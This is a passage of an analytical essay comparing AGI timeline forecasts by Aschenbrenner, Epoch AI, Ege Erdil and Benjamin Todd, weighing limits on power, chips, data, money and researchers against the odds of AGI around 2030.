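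A slower build-out weakens the addendum's dates more than its reasoning. If developers take longer to reach the same ceiling, the same orders of magnitude are spread over more years. The yearly probability of AGI is then lower in the late 2020s, and it falls later and more gradually.

### One training system and the whole industry

Aschenbrenner gave separate figures for total AI investment, which covers every company and includes the chips that run AI for customers. He expected this total to double every year and the largest training system to triple.

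| Year | Investment that year | Power, compared with US electricity production | Chips, compared with TSMC's advanced output in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | 100% | 400% |

Spending is ahead of this schedule. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of it is for AI, but the total leaves out every other company.

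By late October 2026, the same four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). These commitments don't prove that the trillion-dollar cluster is on its way. They include leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, and the companies will divide the money among many sites. A single trillion-dollar training system would take about a third of the total.

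The two tables also include a one-time gain that the addendum omits. In them, the largest training system's share of the AI chips made that year rises from 1–2% in 2024 to about 10% in 2028. Aschenbrenner expected this share to rise as the field consolidated into a few leading labs. Like AI's share of chip production, it can't keep rising tenfold, but it could delay the slowdown. After total investment levels off, a developer can still enlarge its training system for a while by moving chips from other uses. There was plenty of room for this in 2024, when only about 45,000 of Meta's 350,000 H100s were in its largest training systems.

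### Whether criticism of the 2027 forecast affects the addendum

A sympathetic review in The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, grants that Aschenbrenner may well be wrong, because "what can't go on forever, won't". That is a fair warning about a forecast that extrapolates straight trend lines, but it doesn't count against the addendum, where he makes the same point and tries to work out when the trends will slow.

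The comparison with schoolchildren is a weaker part of the 2027 forecast. Aschenbrenner calls it "highly imperfect", yet it is his main reason for thinking five more orders of magnitude would be enough. Nobody has measured the gap between a preschooler and a high-school student in units that also apply to the gap between a student and a researcher. If AGI needs seven orders of magnitude instead of five, it would arrive about two years later at the pace he assumes, still within the addendum's window.

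Running out of training data would be more serious, and Aschenbrenner devotes a section to it. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read, and a large public copy of the web contains about 30 trillion after a simple removal of duplicates. Developers can reuse text, but after about 16 repetitions a model learns almost nothing more. If extra compute stopped improving models, a rapid increase in compute would no longer make AGI likely, and both the 2027 forecast and the first part of the addendum's claim would fail. He thought the labs would find a way around the shortage, for instance by having models learn from their own attempts at problems.

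He also allowed that unhobbling might stall and leave the world with "merely expert chatbots". That is now much less of a worry. By his figures, as relayed in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Chinese report on his latest letter to investors, OpenAI's research organisation now gets about eight working days from AI agents for each human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. Systems that work this much on their own are more than chatbots, though hours of work don't measure research quality.

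### The investor letter of November 2026

Aschenbrenner has largely kept to his dates. In the letter, dated 24 November 2026, he forecasts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, as Dina reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (2026). According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), he expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, and automated researchers to surpass humans by the end of that year. He acknowledges that he assumed the curve behind the Claude figures rather than fitting it to data.

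He also estimates that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year over the past few years, with hardware and algorithms each contributing roughly 3×. That matches the rate he assumed in 2024.

His view of what comes next has changed more. In the addendum he expected algorithmic progress to slow as the supply of talented people ran out. He now thinks it is two to three times as fast as before, because AI does part of the work. METR, using Anthropic's internal data, estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. From 2028, Aschenbrenner expects AI to help design chips and robots to help build data centres, which would ease the physical limits too.

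If he is right, the exception applies and the slow slog may never come. There is already evidence for the first stage, faster research. The second stage is still a forecast, and it matters more for the ceiling because better algorithms don't supply 100 GW of electricity.

The limit on spending could also rise. Aschenbrenner predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will together have annualised revenue of over $1 trillion by the end of 2027, enough to pay for the largest training system he describes in a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in October 2026, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025. Professional investors generally expect it to be between $120 billion and $200 billion by the end of 2027. At that rate, a trillion-dollar training system would cost the company five to eight years of revenue.

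## Epoch AI, 2024 to 2026: how far training compute can grow

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* The paper estimated how much electricity, how many chips and how much data a single developer could obtain by 2030, then calculated the largest training run each would allow. Aschenbrenner's essays, published two months earlier, had instead extended a trend and then checked whether there would be enough money, power and chips to sustain it.

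In 2024, training compute was growing about 4× a year, and the largest runs had reached about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of growth at that rate would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. The training system would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for it.

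### Four limits on a training run

Most of the inputs are uncertain, so the researchers gave each a range and ran simulations that drew values from those ranges. They assumed that a training run lasts two to nine months and that one developer can get 10% to 40% of the available chips or AI data-centre power.

| Limit | What one developer could have by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
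| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays inside the system) | a run of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power is the tightest limit. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected that by 2030 chips would do four times as many calculations per watt, shorter number formats would double that, and runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

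To see whether a developer could get 6 GW, Epoch AI started from the roughly 40 GW that all US data centres could draw in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030. Cloud computing, websites and other ordinary uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, the run would have 8 GW. A single site could probably draw 5 GW at most, enough for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP only if the run lasted more than 300 days.

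Developers could also pay for new power stations. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and the researchers estimated that by 2030 the power supply would cost about 40% as much as the chips. But transmission lines take about ten years to build, and connecting a new plant to the grid takes around five. The researchers therefore counted only the growth that utilities and independent analysts already expected.

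The researchers agreed with Aschenbrenner that chip packaging and memory would run short before the capacity to make the processors themselves. The 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would take up only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant production process. The researchers projected from suppliers' plans that output would grow by 30% to 100% a year. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Their median estimate was that a developer could have 100 million, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

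Data is the most uncertain of the four constraints. The largest known training datasets contained about 15 trillion tokens, and the researchers estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, roughly 30 times as much. Developers usually enlarge a model in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data means a model 30 times the size and 900 times the compute. That comes to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so text alone falls short. Images, audio and video could plausibly triple the supply and raise the limit about ninefold, but nobody knows how much text a second of video is worth to a model. The researchers left out AI-generated data, which they thought could extend the supply but would roughly double the compute for a run.

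Latency is a more distant limit. A model processes one batch of examples and adjusts its settings before starting the next. Within a batch, the data passes through the model's layers in order, and each layer takes a minimum amount of time however many chips share the work. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but past a certain size the model learns little more from each one. These delays cap the size of a run that has to finish within nine months, but the cap is at least 15 times 2 × 10²⁹. Distance between sites still leaves time for many updates, since a signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round an 11,000 km loop of fibre. With two trips per update, a 300-day run has time for 240 million updates.

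### From a 2030 forecast to a slowdown after 2030

The main text of the report gives no date for AGI. Its compute forecast stops at 2030, the year in the title, but the researchers didn't find that growth stops then. The ranges in the table describe what will be available in 2030, and supply will go on growing afterwards. So they aren't permanent ceilings, even though the 4× trend would pass even the upper limit for power within two years of 2030.

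The growth rates behind the ranges are better evidence for a slowdown. In the central case, AI's power capacity grows 47% a year and calculations per watt grow 28%, which together allow about 1.9× as much compute each year. Chip output grows 30% to 100% a year, and each year's chips are 44% faster than the last, which allows 1.9× to 2.9× as much. Training compute grows 4× a year, faster than either limit. Until 2030, one-time gains from longer training runs, shorter number formats and a larger share of the world's chips make up the difference.

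On the report's central figures, a developer in 2030 would have 8 GW for a training run that needs 6 GW. If compute kept growing 4× a year while the power supply allowed only 1.9×, that margin would last about five months. The report's inputs therefore imply a slowdown in the early 2030s, unless someone builds much more power capacity than utilities forecast.

The report's acknowledgements include Shulman, Cotra and Benjamin Todd. Anyone who already thinks, as Shulman does, that the odds of AGI follow the growth of compute can easily use these figures to support the second part of the claim, that AGI comes much later if it doesn't come by about 2030. That premise isn't in the report. Epoch AI does include the exception, pointing out that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so investors would have reason to spend trillions of dollars on pushing the limits back if AI could replace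 human labour.

Two years later, the supply estimates look too low. In the 2024 report's central case, the largest AI company would have about 10 GW in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Chip supply is also growing faster than the report expected. The report implied that the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents before one developer could gather enough of them for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and the world's stock tripled that year. At the same pace, it would pass 100 million in mid-2027.

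Training runs have also kept up. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute needs to grow only 3× a year from there to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. If power and chips are looser limits than they seemed in 2024, the timing of a slowdown depends more on money, which the report mostly left aside.

### The 2025 study and the limits of extrapolation

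Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, covers investment as well as physical supply and again concludes that the trends can last until 2030. The largest models would then take 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, on systems that cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US economic output. Epoch thought revenue could justify this spending, because AI companies' income was tripling every year and at that rate would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. It thought the trends were most likely to break because of a change of mood among investors, tight regulation, shortages of chips or power, or the automation of AI research.

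They also wrote that compute trends can't predict when general intelligence will arrive, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human. Tests may leave out the tasks that AI finds hardest, and on some tests AI wasn't improving with scale at all. Their example was proving a substantial new theorem without help. By late 2026 AI systems were doing that regularly, and an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November. This supports their caution about prediction, although the ability came surprisingly early.

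According to the study, a single frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. Epoch AI expected that capacity to grow 2.3× a year while training compute grew 4× to 5×, so each year's largest run would take a bigger share. The 2024 report estimated that one run could take at most about 26%. Training runs would reach that share between late 2028 and late 2029, after which they could grow only as fast as total capacity. Capacity has since grown faster than 2.3× a year. If it kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, training runs growing 5× a year would reach 26% in the spring of 2030.

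### Why larger projects take longer

A slowdown could also begin earlier and more gently. In a 2025 article on lead times, Epoch AI argued that investors don't know whether AI deserves billions of dollars or trillions. They don't want to multiply spending by a thousand and then find it was a mistake. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024 and met with disbelief. Investors will more probably increase spending tenfold, sell the resulting AI, and look at the returns before deciding on another tenfold increase.

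Each of these steps takes longer than the last, because larger sums run into slower kinds of construction.

| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
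| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI summarises this as one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, or around 2035 with the longer lead times.

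The second date is rough. If the first tenfold increase takes one year longer than before and the second takes two years longer, the total delay is less than three years and the date is about 2033. Near the end of the article, the researchers seem to treat eight extra months per tenfold increase as their best guess, and they allow that it might be four. A determined company can sometimes build much faster than is typical. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size usually takes up to two years.

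Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude. If a developer makes that increase by 2030 and then stops, growth falls from about a third of an order of magnitude a year to almost nothing, and the yearly probability of AGI falls with it. If the increase takes until 2035, growth averages less than a fifth of an order of magnitude a year and doesn't drop suddenly at the end of the decade. In that case, someone who finds no AGI at the end of 2030 would have little reason to conclude that the scale-up was over, because the trillion-dollar system would still be years away.

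The model applies to all the compute a company has. Epoch AI thought training compute could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two, because companies could devote more of their chips to training. The researchers also expected companies to run fewer and smaller experiments once compute growth slowed, which would slow algorithmic progress.

The predicted slowdown in spending hasn't appeared yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects the institute's findings, puts growth in compute spending at 3× a year for OpenAI and 4× for Anthropic. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At 3× a year from 2025, OpenAI's compute would be worth $1 trillion by 2029 before any delay, which offsets part of the correction for lead times. Epoch AI now finds that a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build,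 roughly as long as assumed in the model.

### What the 2026 figures show

Among several measurements from 2026, sales of new AI chips show the clearest sign that the fast growth is slowing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023, during the first wave of demand for ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5× a year since. There are hints that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

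Longer training runs have also added to compute growth, but this source of growth is close to its limit. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, compute growth would slow from 5× a year to about 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

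The current growth rate of training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that there is little data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025, so the usual estimate of 5× a year fits the years up to then better than it fits 2026. The size of data centres is easier to observe. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3× a year.

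The May 2026 article on frontier labs contains Epoch's most direct argument for a coming slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta included, the share was probably less than half. The rest went to recommendation systems, other companies' models, and image and video generation, among other uses. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4× a year while the world's grew 3×, so OpenAI's share was rising.

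In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total, so they have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Their growth then has to fall to the world's rate, or the world has to build faster. To keep growing 4× a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, which is roughly 8% of the world's economic output and the same amount as in Aschenbrenner's table. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

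This is very close to the premise of the two-part claim, but less strong, since the article rejects the idea of a "wall" in 2029. If spending levelled off, companies would still buy $1 trillion of chips a year, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could train new models on the compute they already had. Its author expects the main source of AI's progress to weaken within a few years but doesn't estimate how that would change the odds of AGI.

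### Ege Erdil's case for a longer wait

Researchers who have worked with these data at Epoch AI come to very different conclusions about AGI. One of the longest forecasts is from Ege Erdil, a former researcher there. His *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and around a 30% chance that this happens within ten. Remote work means any job that people can do from home, so an AI that did all of it would roughly meet the definition of AGI.

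Erdil regards revenue as the most reliable trend to extrapolate. In the US, pay makes up about 60% of the economy, and jobs that can be done from home account for 46% of pay, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Scaling this up to the world, with an adjustment for countries with fewer such jobs, gives around $20 trillion. Erdil takes this as the revenue AI would earn if it did all this work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past exponential rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

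Erdil doesn't expect that rate to last. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had grown linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. There is a precedent in internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice since, after adjusting for inflation. Erdil chose a path between linear and sustained exponential growth, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take about 26 years.

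He also doubts that AI could escape the slowdown by automating its own research. A researcher's job involves much more than writing code, so he expects it to be nearly as hard to automate as remote work in general. Finding better algorithms also requires compute for experiments, and many improvements help only at large scale. He gives about a 10% chance that within ten years algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much growth in compute. This argument supports the two-part claim because it implies that algorithmic progress will slow when compute growth does.

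Erdil also argues that AI workers would take a lot of compute to run. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that take many steps. He infers that on the last tasks to be automated, AI will have little or no advantage in speed or cost, and so would need at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaces. He estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which means all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched about 4 million brains. In 20 years, at current rates of improvement, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined.

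That threshold is too high even on his own premise, because most people don't do remote work. If a tenth of the world's population did, AI would need less than a hundredth of the compute he arrives at after 20 years. The estimate for a single brain could also be much too high or much too low.

The most serious objection keeps Erdil's method but changes its inputs. Nvidia sells to AI companies, whose own revenue is closer to what AI's work is worth. That revenue was around $20 billion a year in early 2025 and was tripling annually. Companies also rarely capture the full value of what they sell. If AI companies captured a tenth of it, their revenue would need to reach only $2 trillion, which it would do in mid-2029 if it kept tripling each year. The 80,000 Hours figure for October 2026, around $100 billion, is almost exactly on that path. So the slowdown that Erdil's median depends on has not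 begun in the year and a half since early 2025.

Revenue per chip has also risen, which he didn't expect until AI had automated much of the economy. He calculated that the industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, a figure that had barely changed since 2022. Anthropic fitted this pattern at the end of 2025, with annualised revenue of $9 billion and, by Epoch AI's estimate, probably more than 1 million H100-equivalents. By October 2026 its revenue was nine times as high, while outside forecasts implied that its computing power would grow about fourfold over the whole year, so its revenue per chip had more than doubled.

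This makes a median of 20 years harder to defend on the grounds Erdil chose, but it doesn't show that AI will do all remote work by 2029. Revenue can triple for years while AI takes over only the easier parts of many jobs, and nobody knows what share of the value AI companies will keep.

His forecast also differs from the two-part claim in that his yearly odds stay almost flat, although he expects growth to slow. A 30% chance within ten years implies about 3.5% a year, and an even chance by year 20 implies about 3.3% a year in the second decade. A comment under Sharmake's repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum predicts that the same slowdown will lower the odds. It says the rapid growth in compute, which came from chipmakers switching production to AI, will stop between 2027 and 2033, and that AGI will then be a good deal less likely to come soon.

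In a 2025 debate that Epoch AI published, Matthew Barnett and Erdil agreed that Erdil's timelines were about three times as long as Barnett's. Barnett thought he disagreed with Erdil about as much as with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected AI to surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years.

### Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman on 2030 and after

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data and trends, discussed the next 15 years in a podcast recorded in 2025. Edelman thought training compute was probably already growing a little more slowly than 5× a year. She expected growth to settle at 2.5× to 3× a year once training runs stopped getting longer, though companies could keep up the old pace for a couple of years by using whole data centres for single runs. Both still expected a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by the end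 of the decade.

Sevilla and Edelman described two possibilities after that: either growth slows radically because the next round of construction takes so long, or AI automates enough work to speed up the economy, and the extra output pays for more chips. They expected AI companies to earn several hundred billion dollars a year by 2030, enough to raise economic growth noticeably but not enough to determine which of these happens.

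Asked when AI would do every cognitive task as cheaply as a human, one of them said 2035, with a 90% range from 2027 to somewhere between 2045 and 2050. The other considered 2034 the most likely year. Both expect growth in compute to slow, but their dates are hard to reconcile with the two-part claim, which puts the most likely year before 2031.

Their conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about how much more compute AGI needs. Shulman doesn't know how much it needs, so he spreads his odds evenly over many orders of magnitude, which makes AGI most likely to arrive in the years when compute grows fastest. Sevilla and Edelman have a rough idea of the amount. One of them reasoned that models with 1,000 times the compute of 2025 would still fail at some difficult tasks, and that perhaps another factor of 100 would be enough. Developers could supply that by 2034 if compute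 grew 3.2× a year after 2030. For someone who expects AGI to need slightly more compute than the fast period provides, a moderate slowdown delays AGI by a few years and makes the 2030s the most likely decade for it.

Researchers at Epoch AI have so far been too cautious about what each level of compute would bring in mathematics. They predicted that by the end of the decade AI would have done most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, and one of them thought the Riemann hypothesis might be solved within five years. It took little more than one. If other abilities also arrive with less compute than they expected, AGI could come before growth in compute slows. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a computer can check a proof. It can't check the tasks they expected to come last in the same way, such as fine motor control and keeping track of a changing situation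 over a long period.

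## Benjamin Todd and 80,000 Hours, 2025 and 2026: compute and researchers both run short

80,000 Hours, named for the number of hours in a typical career, is a charity that helps people find careers working on the world's most pressing problems. It has ranked the transition to powerful AI first among those problems since 2016. In early 2025 it made AI its focus, and it now urges people to take jobs that reduce the largest risks, such as AI systems that seek power or help someone make a biological weapon. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), its staff called the change "taking a bet" and acknowledged that other people expect AGI at different dates.

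In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published his article on AGI by 2030, which he revised in October 2026. He puts more weight on the supply of researchers than Shulman and Aschenbrenner do, and expects AI companies to run short of both researchers and chips by the early 2030s. He also estimates how much the two shortages would slow progress, which Aschenbrenner doesn't do.

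Both the charity and Todd have a stake in early dates for AGI. Todd told a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum that, in his experience, people take AI risk most seriously when they believe powerful AI might come soon. He told another that his investments already depended heavily on short timelines. He describes himself as a non-expert who brings together what experts say.

### What changed between the two versions

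| | March 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of AGI | At least human level at most cognitive tasks | Better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks |
| Yearly revenue of frontier AI | Over $10 billion | About $100 billion |
| AI chips TSMC could make by switching from other chips | Five times as many | Twice as many |
| How long the present growth lasts | Until 2028, perhaps 2032 | Until at least 2028 |
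| Pace after the slowdown | 2.5 years of progress takes over 14 | Two years of progress takes 5–7 |
| Turning point | 2028–2032 | 2028–2032 |
| Odds | About 50:50 between transformative AI by around 2030 and slower progress | 40% fast, 30% medium, 30% long or other |

Todd admits that the pace of AI progress surprised him, but he has not raised his odds of the fast scenario. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models had reached the top of the scale by September 2026. He now gives the fast scenario 40%, slightly less than the 50% he gave its nearest equivalent in 2025. His stricter definition of AGI may explain part of this. He has also added a separate scenario for cases in between, which he previously had to count on one side or the other.

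In both versions, Todd says that putting the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10% is overconfident. In the revision for 80,000 Hours, he adds that his own figure is "significantly higher".

### The limit on chips

In 2025 Todd listed money first among the bottlenecks, but he now considers chips the bigger problem. The systems that companies are already building for 2028 could train a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars, but he thinks AI revenue could reach that level in one to three years if current trends continue.

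The one-time gain from switching TSMC's production lines to AI chips is nearly used up. AI chips already take up about half of its most advanced capacity, so their share can double only once more. After that, TSMC has to build new factories, which need lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines. Todd thinks that even at maximum output, ASML might supply only enough of them for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029.

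If chips also improve by 30% a year, compute grows by 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 times a year, compared with about 3x now. The ninefold increase that takes two years at 3x would take 4.9 years at 1.56x. Todd writes that two years of progress would take "3–5", and five is right for compute alone. Three is about right if better algorithms keep tripling effective compute each year, because the combined growth is then 4.7x a year instead of 9x.

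Todd's figure of 20% comes from Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis and is not related to Dwarkesh Patel. In a March 2026 interview with his namesake, Dylan Patel was more pessimistic than Todd about switching production, saying that phones and PCs had no more capacity to give up. He then estimated how many AI chips ASML's machines could support:

1. One gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips needs about 55,000 of the most advanced processor wafers. Each goes through an ASML machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips bring the total to roughly 2 million.
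2. A machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. That is almost 600,000 passes a year, so it takes about three and a half machines to make a gigawatt of chips each year.
3. Chipmakers have 250 to 300 machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700.
4. Those 700 machines could make chips for 200 GW of new AI computing a year, if nobody used them for anything else.

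By 2030, 100 new machines would add about 17% to the number in use. Patel left out improvements in the machines' speed, which could easily account for the rest of Todd's 20%.

ASML (2026) has since announced faster growth. In July 2026, it put its capacity for that year at about 65 standard machines of this type, planned 30% more for 2027, and was considering another 30% for 2028. Both increases would bring capacity to 110 machines a year in 2028, two years ahead of Patel's estimate. But because new machines add to a large existing stock, the number in use would grow only about 27% a year even if ASML's output kept growing 30% a year until 2030. Compute growth that takes two years at today's pace would still take more than four.

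The slowdown may also begin earlier and more gently than Todd's figures suggest. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, recorded in August 2026, Dylan Patel expected the world to add 30 GW of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027, about 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. If each new gigawatt does 30% more calculations than the previous year's, the compute added each year grows 2.2x in 2027 and about 1.8x in both 2028 and 2029. But Patel says the newest chips have three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation, which would keep growth faster for longer.

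OpenAI and Anthropic can postpone their own slowdown by taking a larger share of new compute. Patel expected them to get 40% to 50% of the compute added in 2027, up from about 30% in 2026. To keep tripling their compute through 2028, they would need 70% to 80% of that year's new supply. He thought this would be hard because they would have to pay perhaps $25 million to $50 million a year for each megawatt, compared with $10 million to $15 million now.

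### Whether revenue could remove the limit

Todd acknowledges that if a shortage of lithography machines were keeping AI companies from trillions of dollars in revenue, someone might find a way to make more machines. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on factories and equipment in the past five years, which is small compared with that revenue.

In the August interview, Dwarkesh Patel argued this more forcefully. By his estimate, $6 billion spent on chip factories yields a gigawatt of chips every year, and each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year. Over five years, the first year's chips earn for all five, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of $1.5 trillion. Even if half of that goes to other suppliers, the return is more than 100 times the investment. He found it hard to believe that nobody would use such profits to expand production.

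Dylan Patel agreed that money would eventually increase the supply, but he thought the demand would take years to reach the companies at the far end of the supply chain. The German firm Carl Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, and he guessed that fewer than 1,000 people there do this work, all of them highly specialised. He said he would raise his 2030 figure if Zeiss got $10 billion and every other supplier got a similar sum. He didn't expect anyone to spend that much before 2029, because AI investment already exceeds what the AI companies earn.

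A chip factory takes two to three years to build, and its suppliers need time to expand first. If AI companies started paying for this expansion in 2029, the extra chips would start arriving around 2032. Compute growth could therefore slow for several years even if AI revenue is enough to restore it, so a slowdown in 2030 would not prove that the period of fast growth was over.

Electricity is a separate limit, and Todd understates it by putting AI's needs at 4% of US electricity by 2028. In his notes, he compares those needs with the full capacity of US power stations, about 1,230 GW plus almost 160 GW due by 2028. Those stations produce only about 500 GW on average. AI data centres run day and night, so 4% of capacity is about 11% of the electricity produced. Ten times as much would exceed all the electricity the US generates today.

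A larger grid is still easier to build than more lithography machines. Todd points out that electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. Dylan Patel likewise considers power stations and data centres far simpler than chip factories.

### The limit on researchers

Like Aschenbrenner, Todd expects algorithmic progress to slow once companies run short of people to hire, because steady progress needs a workforce that keeps doubling. If the workforce has to double every two years, a field with 10,000 researchers today would need 320,000 in ten years.

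OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025, a doubling about every 14 months. At that pace it would have 30,000 in 2029 and 300,000 in 2033. Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled in size between 2021 and March 2025, and the number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years. The companies' headcounts include people who sell their products, and Todd says it is hard to count those who improve the models. He estimates that the number of people improving the models has to double every one to three years. He thinks this can continue until the end of the decade and will probably become difficult in the early 2030s.

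The shortage of chips makes this worse by limiting experiments. Todd estimates that if both inputs slow dramatically, two years of progress could take five to seven years. The table shows the assumptions behind this estimate, which starts from growth of 3x a year in both compute and algorithms.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Time for two years of today's progress |
|---|---|---|
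| 3x | 3x | 2 years |
| 1.56x | 3x | 2.8 years |
| 1.56x | 1.56x | 4.9 years |
| 1.56x | 1.2x | 7 years |

Todd's first range runs from three years, if algorithmic progress doesn't slow, to five, if it slows in proportion to growth in compute. Five to seven years requires algorithmic progress to slow even more than growth in compute does. That is possible if hiring stalls while experiments become scarce, but it is the pessimistic end of what his argument supports.

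Todd's first version was much more pessimistic. He wrote that if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of 3x, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. He counts such a leap as a 500-fold increase in effective compute. If each factor grows by 50% a year, effective compute grows 2.25x a year and the leap takes less than eight years. His figure of 14 years is roughly right only if their combined growth is 50% a year. The revised estimate is more consistent with his assumptions and makes the slowdown about half as severe.

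AI is also starting to ease the shortage of researchers. Anthropic's staff estimated in surveys that AI let them code 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later they estimated 4 times as fast. But Todd notes that programmers spend much of their time on other things, such as deciding what to build. If coding is half of the job, quadrupling its speed raises total output by 60%, and even instant coding would only double it. Doubling output replaces one doubling of the workforce, which Todd estimates would postpone the shortage by one to three years, so AI would have to take over the rest of the job to end the shortage.

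### The race and its three outcomes

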